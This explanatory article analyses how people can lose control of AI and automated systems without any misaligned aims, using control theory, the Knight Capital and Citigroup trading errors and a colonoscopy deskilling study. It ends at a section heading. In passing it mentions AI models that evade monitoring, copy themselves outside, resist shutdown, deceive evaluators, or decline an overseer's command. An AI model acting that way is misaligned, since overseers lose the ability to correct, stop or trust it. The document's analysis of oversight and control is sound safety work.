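# Functional loss of control: how oversight of an AI system can fail while the model stays aligned

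## What control of an AI system consists of, and two ways to lose it

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system for which they are responsible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this concern in the first decades of computing. It has usually centred on a system that acquires aims its developers never intended, conceals them and resists shutdown. Researchers call such a system misaligned. An aligned model has aims and behaviour that match what its developers and users intend.

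People can lose control of an aligned model too. Suppose a bank sets an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input) to close dormant accounts, using a list that is three months old. The agent closes four hundred accounts a minute, paying out balances and notifying credit agencies, while the staff's screen shows a rising count of closures and no errors. It takes an hour for a clerk to connect angry customers' calls with the job. By then the agent has closed 24,000 accounts, an unknown number of them in daily use. The agent has no hidden purpose, but the staff have learned what it was doing, and to whom, too late to undo all the damage.

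Whether a model is aligned and whether people can control it are therefore separate questions, and the answers combine in four ways.

| | People can control it | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | An agent drafts letters to customers, and a clerk reads each one before it goes out. | An agent closes accounts from a stale list faster than staff can notice, check and reverse. |
| Not aligned | A model in a sealed test environment copies files that its instructions put off limits; engineers see this and switch it off. | A model disables its monitoring, copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after the shutdown order. |

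Functional loss of control, shown in the right-hand column, is the state in which overseers can no longer tell what a system is doing, or can no longer change or stop it in time, whatever its aims. Goal-directed rogue behaviour belongs to the bottom row, where a system pursues aims its overseers do not share and acts against their control, sometimes unsuccessfully. In the bottom right-hand cell, rogue behaviour has caused the loss of control. Rogue behaviour cannot explain the loss in the top right-hand cell, because the model there is doing what people meant it to do.

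Some researchers would leave that top right-hand cell empty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment with the developers' intentions as sufficient for control, so a perfectly aligned system stays controllable. Whether this holds depends largely on whether alignment includes keeping people informed. The bank's agent did what its users intended, in the ordinary sense of the word, but this did not give them control.

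### Passive and active loss of control

"Functional loss of control" is a description, not an established term. The nearest established term is "passive loss of control", from the International AI Safety Report. Some thirty nations and several international organisations commissioned the report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Uuk and colleagues restate the distinction its 2025 edition drew between passive and active scenarios. In passive scenarios, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems' decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for effective oversight to be practical. In active scenarios, the systems themselves get around or oppose human oversight.

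The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions the distinction between active and passive loss of control only in a footnote. Its discussion of loss of control covers only active scenarios, and the footnote refers readers interested in passive ones to the section on human autonomy, which partly discusses similar scenarios. That section treats the subject as a matter of individual psychology. For example, it describes a randomised experiment on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

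The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines loss of control narrowly, as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For that to happen, the systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity. The bank's agent falls outside this definition because it has no such propensity. The report covers present-day unintended behaviour separately, under reliability.

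*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the 2026 definition because it is narrow, arguing that catastrophic and existential cases call for a different urgency from the rest. That distinction is useful to emergency planners, but the definition is less suited to explaining how control fails. It classifies cases by outcome, so the same fault may or may not count as loss of control depending on what the system was connected to.

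Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds, and companies and regulators have written their own. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, surveyed the literature and found that some definitions implicitly include failures already occurring in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent ones. It proposed three degrees, based on how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The bank incident would be a deviation or, if enough customers were harmed, a bounded loss of control, because staff could halt the agent as soon as they knew they should.

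Active loss of control can also be gradual. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about its report on warning signs describes loss of control in 2026 as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening". Its examples are active behaviours, in which models deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown.

Passive and functional loss of control overlap but are not identical. Passive loss of control mainly concerns institutions or whole societies that come to rely too heavily on AI. Functional loss of control can happen to a single team in one afternoon, even if no one trusts the AI too much, because a log failed to record something or a stop command sat in a queue.

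### The control loop and the process model

Engineers describe control as a loop. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls the three steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. The loop doesn't require a machine. A company runs a slower version of it when it collects sales data for years before expanding into a new country.

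The middle step requires more than a measurement. A reading of 17 degrees is useless unless something in the thermostat's design reflects the fact that the boiler warms the room. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby formalized this in 1970 as the "good regulator" theorem, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Chin and colleagues draw from it the practical condition that whoever decides must understand the system well enough to predict what an intervention will do, both now and later.

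Safety engineers call this picture the process model. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed and that safety-critical industries have used for decades. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. In a control loop, a controller sends commands through an actuator to a controlled process, a sensor returns information, and the controller uses its process model to choose the next command. When the controller is a person, the process model is that person's understanding of how the system works, built up from education and experience. For an AI system in operation, the available commands include changing its standing instructions, adding safeguards to its interface, replacing the model and, in the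 extreme, emergency shutdown.

The method suits the top right-hand cell of the table because it does not require any component to be at fault. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can reach a dangerous state even when every AI component runs exactly as trained. They list six ways in which a controller's process model can be wrong about an AI. Three involve misaligned aims: the training objective differed from the intended one, the model learned some other objective during training, or it behaved well in tests and differently in use. The other three can arise without misaligned aims. People may underestimate what the model can do and build safeguards that are too weak. They may overestimate it and rely on it for work beyond its abilities. They may also keep using the same procedures after conditions have drifted from those in which the model was trained.

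A process model can also decay while everything seems to be going well. Organisations grow complacent when no failure has occurred, and operators' understanding of the system falls behind as the system changes. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, describe such weaknesses as accumulating unnoticed until some event triggers several at once. Investigators then tend to fix whatever set off the failure without addressing the underlying decay.

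*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies the same family of methods to companies that develop advanced AI, poses four questions for finding where the control loop broke. In the bank example, each could reveal a different failure. The controller may have had correct information and still given an unsafe command, for example if a manager knew the list was old but let the job run to meet a deadline. The information may have been wrong or late, for example if the screen counted closures while complaints went to a different department. The command may have been right but never arrived, because the order to stop was waiting behind five thousand pending jobs. Or the command may have arrived without the process responding as expected, for example if the agent halted but the payment system kept working through the instructions it already held.

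A misaligned model that ignored the order to stop would fall under the last question, and one that falsified its reports would fall under the question about information, so neither needs its own category. Alongside lost revenue and leaked trade secrets, the paper's list of unacceptable outcomes for an AI company includes the loss of human control over internal infrastructure or the company's own code, with no mention of the AI's goals.

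One scenario in Barrett and colleagues is hard to assign to a single row of the table. An AI is acting in line with the system's intended objectives when a controller issues a command that would put the system in a hazardous state, and the AI does not carry it out. The AI may be right, but this is still a loss of control because the controller's command had no effect. The paper presents a method for finding hazards and tries it out on an invented case of an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chat messages. The method shows how such failures can happen but does not estimate how often they do.

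### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues complain that people write at length about losing control but seldom define control. Under their definition, which does not mention machines, someone is in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to come about anyway, and then reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a lottery win, because no honest method can reliably produce one.

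Four requirements follow. First, the person or organisation must be able to set goals and change them; a traveller who refuses to change route when the road is blocked will miss the flight. Second, there must be a working control loop. Third, there must be enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in the surroundings, which Ashby called requisite variety. A boiler too small for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year, because capacity includes speed. Fourth, if subordinate parts with their own goals do some of the work, those goals must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, but they don't have to care about its market share.

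Misalignment is a failure of only the last requirement. Each of the others can fail even when every subordinate part pursues the right goal. Chin and colleagues give Air France Flight 447 as an example of failed sensing. Ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, and the unreliable readings eventually led to complete loss of control of the aircraft.

People can therefore lose control without an AI gaining any. For example, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence, or journals flooded with fake papers, lose some of their ability to do their work because they receive more than they can check.

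The four requirements in this framework overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. A part that keeps pursuing an outdated goal has failed to reset its goals, but it could equally be called misaligned. So although misalignment is the failure of one requirement in four, that doesn't mean it causes a quarter of the cases in which control is lost. The definition is also broad enough to cover both a missed flight and the end of civilisation, so the term needs further specification before it is useful.

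The paper specifies control relative to a person and a level. A shepherd with a good dog, for example, controls the flock without controlling each sheep. The bank's operations staff lost control of the agent for an hour, but the bank may never have lost control of its business, because it can reopen accounts and compensate customers. Any claim that people have lost control should therefore name the people and the goal. Functional loss of control is narrower than the general notion in Chin and colleagues, because it concerns the loop and the capacity by which particular overseers control a particular AI system.

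### Oversight without control

Policy documents often treat "human oversight" and "human control" as the same thing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them, starting from older writing on company boards. In that writing, control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while oversight means monitoring what others do. The paper then classes control as operational. People exercise it before or while a system runs, for example through programmed limits or an operator who can halt the system. It classes oversight as either a matter of policy and governance or a review after the event, such as an audit or accident report.

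Oversight here means watching, checking and reviewing, while control includes the power to direct or stop the system. The two overlap somewhat, since Manheim and Homewood also recognise an "active oversight" in which a person watches in real time and steps in.

Oversight that is meant to prevent harm depends on control. A detector that flags a suspicious payment prevents nothing unless somebody can block the payment. At the bank, a thorough monthly audit would have been respectable oversight, but it would have established which customers lost their accounts, and why, about three weeks after the fact. That delay is acceptable for some purposes, such as catching certain frauds where the bank can still reverse the transaction. If nobody can reverse the effect, the audit helps only later customers.

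Engineers can control a system without human supervision in narrow settings. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers keep it safe by fixing its limits in advance. This works because they know the whole system and every condition it will operate in. Manheim and Homewood doubt that the same approach would work for AI systems whose context changes or whose scope of action nobody has limited.

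Placing a person in the loop does not guarantee control. Some organisations require a person to approve each automated decision but leave no room for that person's judgement, so the approval is only a formality. Manheim and Homewood are most concerned with limits on understanding, because a supervisor who cannot recognise a failure cannot respond to it. They distinguish reviewers who sometimes make mistakes from reviewers who lack the knowledge to spot a certain kind of error. A second review helps in the first case, but adding reviewers does not help if none of them understands what they are looking at.

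### What a display can hide

Control theory makes these points precise. Engineers describe a system by its state, the set of numbers that determine what it will do next. The counterpart for an AI agent is its operational state, which covers what it is doing now, its permissions, the data it is working on and its effects so far. Two properties, which date from Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960, determine what an operator can do with a state. A system is observable if an operator can work out its whole state from the record of its displayed readings and the commands given. It is controllable if the available commands can move it from any state to any other.

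A hypothetical system has two quantities, both starting at 100. At each step, it multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 1.1. The operators' screen shows only the first.

| Step | On the screen | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 |
| 20 | 12 | 673 |
| 30 | 4 | 1,745 |

If the screen shows something undesirable, such as an error count, the figures look excellent throughout. Meanwhile, the hidden quantity grows by a factor of about 2.6 in ten steps and more than 17 in thirty. Reading the screen more carefully would not help, because it would show the same figures if the hidden quantity had started at zero or at a million.

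Kalman's rank test detects this without running the system. The display shows all of the first quantity and none of the second, so its row of weights is (1, 0). In terms of today's state, the row for the reading one step later is (0.9, 0). Each row gives an equation about the unknown state, and two unknowns need two independent equations. Here the second row is 0.9 times the first, so the rank, which is the number of independent rows, is 1 instead of the required 2, and the system is not observable. In general, for a system with *n* quantities, the test stacks the rows for the first *n* readings and checks whether their rank is *n*, since further readings cannot raise it.

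If the screen instead shows the sum of the two quantities, the rows become (1, 1) and (0.9, 1.1), which are independent, so the system is observable. The first three readings are 200, 200 and 202. An operator who knows the two multipliers can recover the hidden quantity from the first two readings. Subtracting 0.9 times the first reading from the second leaves 20, and dividing that by 0.2 gives 100. An operator who doesn't know the multipliers sees what looks like a flat line. The two operators have the same data and differ only in their process models. The calculation is also sensitive to error, since an error of 1 in the second reading changes the answer by 5.

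Failing the test is dangerous when the hidden quantity grows. If the screen instead showed the growing quantity and hid the shrinking one, the rank would still be 1, but the failure would be harmless because the hidden quantity would fade without intervention.

Controllability is the corresponding property for commands. If the operators have a perfect display but a lever that acts only on the first quantity, they can watch the second one grow but can't do anything about it. Manheim and Homewood summarize the classical result as saying that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. Strictly, the mathematical property concerns only what the commands can affect, but steering a system in practice requires knowledge of how it behaves, readings that reveal its state, and a command that acts on the part that matters.

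This example involves only two multiplications and a poor choice of what to display, with no goals, deception or resistance. In the bank's case, the screen showed completed closures and technical errors but not the number of active customers without an account. The comparison is limited because nobody can write down the multipliers for an AI agent working in a bank, and its behaviour can't be reduced to two independent numbers. The arithmetic proves that a display can look healthy while the system's state gets worse, but it doesn't show how common this is. The lack of known multipliers is not reassuring either, because operators need them to run the test.

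### The intervention window

Seeing the state and having a lever is still not enough if both come late. The intervention window is the time between the start of a harmful course of events and the point where it can no longer be undone. Within it people have to do four things, and control requires that

*time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.*

Manheim and Homewood describe the failure as a speed mismatch, in which harm occurs before the control system can react or, where a person is involved, before that person can understand and react.

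The two-quantity system shows how soon it can become too late to intervene. If operators can remove up to 30 units of the hidden quantity per step, and it grows by 10% each step, they can reduce it only while it is below 300. Without intervention, it rises from 285 at step 11 to 314 at step 12, with nothing dramatic to mark the change. Step 11 is therefore the last step at which operators can start and still bring the quantity down, provided they keep intervening. If they start at step 12, it keeps growing, though more slowly than before.

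Faster growth shortens the window for intervention disproportionately. With a multiplier of 1.2 instead of 1.1, the hidden quantity grows faster and becomes too large for the lever to control at 150 instead of 300, so the last useful moment to act is step 2. If the operators inspected the quantity every ten steps, they would have one step to understand, decide and act in the slower system, but in the faster system the inspection would come eight steps too late. Requisite variety and time are also connected, since a stronger lever would have lengthened the window.

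Any of the four times can use up the window. An off switch that works in a second did not help the bank, because detection alone took an hour. Barrett and colleagues note that a human controller who is too slow to react to an AI system must predict its behavior instead, and may do so badly when the system is complex and fast. They also describe controllers who detect a problem and understand that they should take the system offline, but never decide to, because revenue or an essential service depends on it or because they have staked their reputation on it. Delay also affects the outer loops. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on AI risk named after Leveson's book, quotes her remark that standards can take years to develop or change and so may lag behind the technology they govern.

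People can also lengthen the window instead of acting faster, and they can do so without changing the model's aims. If the bank had capped its agent at ten accounts a minute, the clerk would have been no quicker, but the agent would have processed 600 accounts in that hour instead of 24,000. If the agent had suspended accounts for a week before paying out the balances, the staff could have reversed nearly everything.

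### A gap in the evidence

Research on loss of control has concentrated on the kind caused by misaligned models. Uuk and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that writers on the subject consider dangerous, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the judgment does not account for newer systems now in use.

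The review leaves out passive loss of control and the deliberate delegation of decisions. Within active loss of control, it considers only power-seeking, in which a system acquires resources, preserves itself and resists interference because doing so helps with almost any objective. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control without power-seeking remains possible under their definition, but they set it aside because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That choice is defensible, but it means the verdict of "weakly plausible" is not evidence for or against the plausibility of cases like the bank's. All eight properties describe the AI rather than what its overseers can see or how fast they can act.

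Functional loss of control has received less study under the name "loss of control", but a good deal under other names. Manheim and Homewood point out that the trouble with putting humans in automated loops is not new, and cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, on the operators of automated industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to take over when it fails, but deprives them of the daily practice they need to do it well.

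## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading program its operators could not read

Knight Capital, a brokerage in Jersey City, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because an automated trading program sent millions of unintended orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. The program followed fixed rules and had no aims of its own, so misaligned aims cannot have caused the loss of control.

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

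Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The program at fault, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) from other parts of Knight's system. For each one, it sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues.

### An old function and a reused flag

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the market had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the function had no working check to stop it, but this did no harm as long as nothing called it.

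In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes/no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" meant the new exchange programme on servers with the new code, but still meant Power Peg on servers with the old code.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

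### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when SMARS processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading. Another Knight system began sending automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30.

Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The wording cannot have helped, since a reader would have had to remember a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier, and "disabled" sounds more reassuring than alarming. In control-loop terms, a sensor had detected the fault and the reading had reached people, but it did not change their understanding of the system.

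When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth repeatedly sent child orders for each flagged parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the market had already filled the parent orders, but that information never reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order, at an average of about 1,500 trades a second.

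At the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account mixed positions from several sources. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to know them by heart. In heavy trading it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

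The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. By the time the orders stopped, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. If those positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

The SEC's findings give no clock times between the market's opening and the end of the 45 minutes, so the order of events is clearer than the intervals between them. Knight had no procedure for handling such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, who searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading in the live market.

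While trying to fix the problem, Knight uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code then processed the flag on those servers too, so further flagged orders arriving there triggered Power Peg, as they had on the eighth server. If SMARS spread flagged orders evenly over its servers, the share that triggered Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them.

### A repair based on the wrong diagnosis

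The SEC did not record what the technicians believed, but their decision to remove the new code from seven servers makes most sense if they blamed that code. This would have been a reasonable guess, since the trouble started on the first morning of the programme for which Knight had written it. The actual problem, which fitted the timing equally well, was that the eighth server lacked the new code and needed it added.

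The technicians needed evidence that would distinguish the two cases, such as a count of outgoing orders for each server or a comparison of the files on all eight. The 97 emails would also have helped, because they named the old function, but according to the SEC, Knight did not use them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

Because the technicians' process model was wrong, their intervention caused harm. If they had been unable to change the servers, Power Peg would have stayed on only one of them.

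Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have required much less knowledge than repairing it, because technicians didn't need to know why the router was flooding the market with orders. But disconnecting it would have interrupted legitimate business, since SMARS normally carried one percent or more of all trading in listed US shares, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do so. Meanwhile, the time for effective intervention was running out, because after each completed trade Knight would have to sell or buy back the shares at whatever price the market offered.

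The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, so other investors traded at distorted prices, and some gained while others lost. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press report *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and its rival Getco helped rescue the firm and later merged with it.

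SMARS followed its code throughout, but it is not a clear example of an aligned system. Alignment covers behaviour as well as aims, and the eighth server did not behave as Knight intended. The other seven servers come closer, because they behaved exactly as Knight intended until its own staff changed them.

### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this kind of failure half a century earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He argued that people can lose effective control of a machine that is no more intelligent than they are, simply because they are slow, as when a driver sees a wall too late to brake.

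Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is useless without information. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves yet be unable to stand because the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position. Similarly, when a machine handles data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the further example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop it, Wiener remarked, he might have drowned before he found it. Knight's technicians were in a similar position, looking for the fault while the program kept sending orders.

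Writers on AI alignment often quote another line from the article, that we had better be quite sure the purpose put into the machine is the one we really desire. Wiener gave this advice for cases where a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete.

Choosing a program's purpose well gives no protection when a different program is running. Knight's new code had the right purpose, but the firm wrongly believed it was running on all eight servers.

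### How far the comparison with AI goes

Knight's software was simple enough for investigators to trace the loss to a counter moved in 2005 and a server missed in 2012. A large AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so engineers may be unable to explain a failure as exactly, even with months to study it. Knight's staff could not solve their problem in time even though their software was easier to understand.

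Testing is harder too. The European Securities and Markets Authority's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) warns that small recalibrations of a trading model can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Knight had a definite moment, in 2005, when it should have retested Power Peg, but when owners adjust a model continually, no single adjustment may seem large enough to call for a test. The briefing also says firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

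SMARS had no means of judging that filling one order 19,000 times was absurd. A capable AI model might recognise this, stop and ask. That would be a real protection if people could rely on it, but the model would need to see that the orders were already full, and SMARS did not receive that information.

The most serious objection to the comparison is that Knight was careless. It did not check the orders leaving SMARS against those entering it, and it had no procedure for halting SMARS if it malfunctioned. Its limit on how far an order's price could differ from the market price did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the opening. In 2011, its compliance staff assessed the firm's safeguards largely by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later that year, another Knight system traded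 on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed only that problem.

Knight was also violating the market access rule of 2010. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in what it described as its first enforcement action under that rule. Most companies that deploy AI agents set at least some limits on them, so Knight's experience may be a poor guide to what would happen at a firm with working safeguards. The rules that now govern automated trading, and a later accident at a firm with many more controls, are better evidence of how much such safeguards achieve.

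### What limits and kill switches can do

The market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. A firm's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply. The rule does not expressly require a kill switch, a way to halt trading at once. In March 2026, the compliance company DFIN still described the rule as current in *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2026).

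European law is more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to review material changes before they go live, set several kinds of automatic limit, and have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. ESMA explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm must be able to withdraw all these orders with a single decision, though not necessarily with a single button.

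These measures would have helped Knight to very different degrees.

| EU requirement | Likely effect at Knight |
|---|---|
| Maximum size for a single order | Little or none. Trades averaged about 100 shares. |
| Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions | Large. It would have stopped the server without anyone having to find the fault. |
| Alert within five seconds of unexpected trading | Modest. Staff saw the positions at the opening but did not understand them. |
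| Kill functionality | Large if staff had used it early. It cancels waiting orders but cannot reverse completed trades. |

A kill switch mainly shortens the time people need to act once they have decided to stop the system. An automatic limit can stop the harm before anyone notices it, so it works even when the staff's process model is wrong. A selective kill switch depends on that model. The European Commission notes that to withdraw orders effectively, a firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order. Knight's staff could see the positions in the 33 Account but did not know where they came from, so their safe option was to stop everything.

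Many such controls limited the damage from a trading error at Citigroup's London trading arm on 2 May 2022. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field, creating an order for $444 billion. Limits that the trader could not override blocked $255 billion of it, and other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the rest was executing. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount but only about 0.3% of the mistaken order. It lost $48 million.

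The controls that relied on people did badly. A single pop-up window showed the trader 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, adds that one monitoring team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team, covering for colleagues on leave, did not react to 284 alerts. In the end the trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the order, about 20 minutes before one of the teams sent an email about the incident.

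Automatic limits have gaps too, because someone has to choose the right quantity to limit and a sensible figure for it. Citigroup's London desk had no absolute cap on the total value of a basket of shares, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The London desk's cap on each stock in a basket was $2 billion, which the firm later cut to $250 million.

Such limits suit trading unusually well because dollars, shares and orders are easy to count. An AI agent that edits files or answers customers can do serious damage in a few permitted steps, with no running total to cap. Limits also only give people time to respond. Under the European rules, a system that shuts itself down after too many repeated executions stays off until a designated employee turns it back on, and that employee still has to work out what went wrong.

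## Colonoscopy, 2025: doctors' skill after months of AI assistance

Knight's staff could not tell in time what had gone wrong with their system. People can also gradually lose the skill needed for such work while the system runs well and gives them no reason to worry. The most direct evidence that AI can have this effect on experienced doctors comes from colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge this work by the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software marks possible growths on the camera's picture as the doctor works. The doctor decides whether each mark is right and is also supposed to notice growths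 the software misses.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how experienced doctors performed without this software after they had become used to it. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. "Deskilling" is the usual name for a loss of skill that follows automation.

### The Polish study

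Four Polish centres taking part in a trial introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The trial switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

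| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per hundred colonoscopies.

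If the doctors did become worse at searching, the centres lost part of their check on the software without any fault in the software itself. A hospital that tracked only its AI-assisted detection rate could not have seen this, because that rate combines the doctor's finds with the software's. However, the study tested doctors with the software off, so it did not directly measure how well they search independently while it is on, which is how they would catch growths it misses.

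The software's benefit is less clear than the usual account of the study implies. In the later period, doctors found adenomas more often with it than without it, but the 3-point gap could be due to chance, and the assisted rate was still below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. A pooled analysis of 20 earlier randomised trials found that such software raised detection by about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if doctors in those trials had also become worse at working without it, part of that gain came from a weakened comparison group.

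### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) traced the problems of operators in automated plants to how designers divide the work. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over from it.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner and be unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or their own corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge of how the plant works also fades, and classroom teaching does not replace it, because people learn it by trying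 things and seeing the results.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. In control-loop terms, they were updating their process model. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. Operators usually have to step in because something unusual has gone wrong, and handling it takes more skill than normal.

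Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer is used because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

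Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. One remedy was to let operators control the process manually for a short period in each shift. Another was practice on simulators, although nobody can program a simulator with an unforeseen fault. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they have the fewest chances to learn on the job.

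This argument only partly fits the Polish doctors, because they had not stopped practising. In the later period they did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months seems a short time for skill built over decades to fade. A change in attention is more plausible. A doctor used to the software marking growths may search less thoroughly when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the picture when the software was helping. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were not fully using it. That should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients would be no better off in the meantime.

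### Other explanations for the fall

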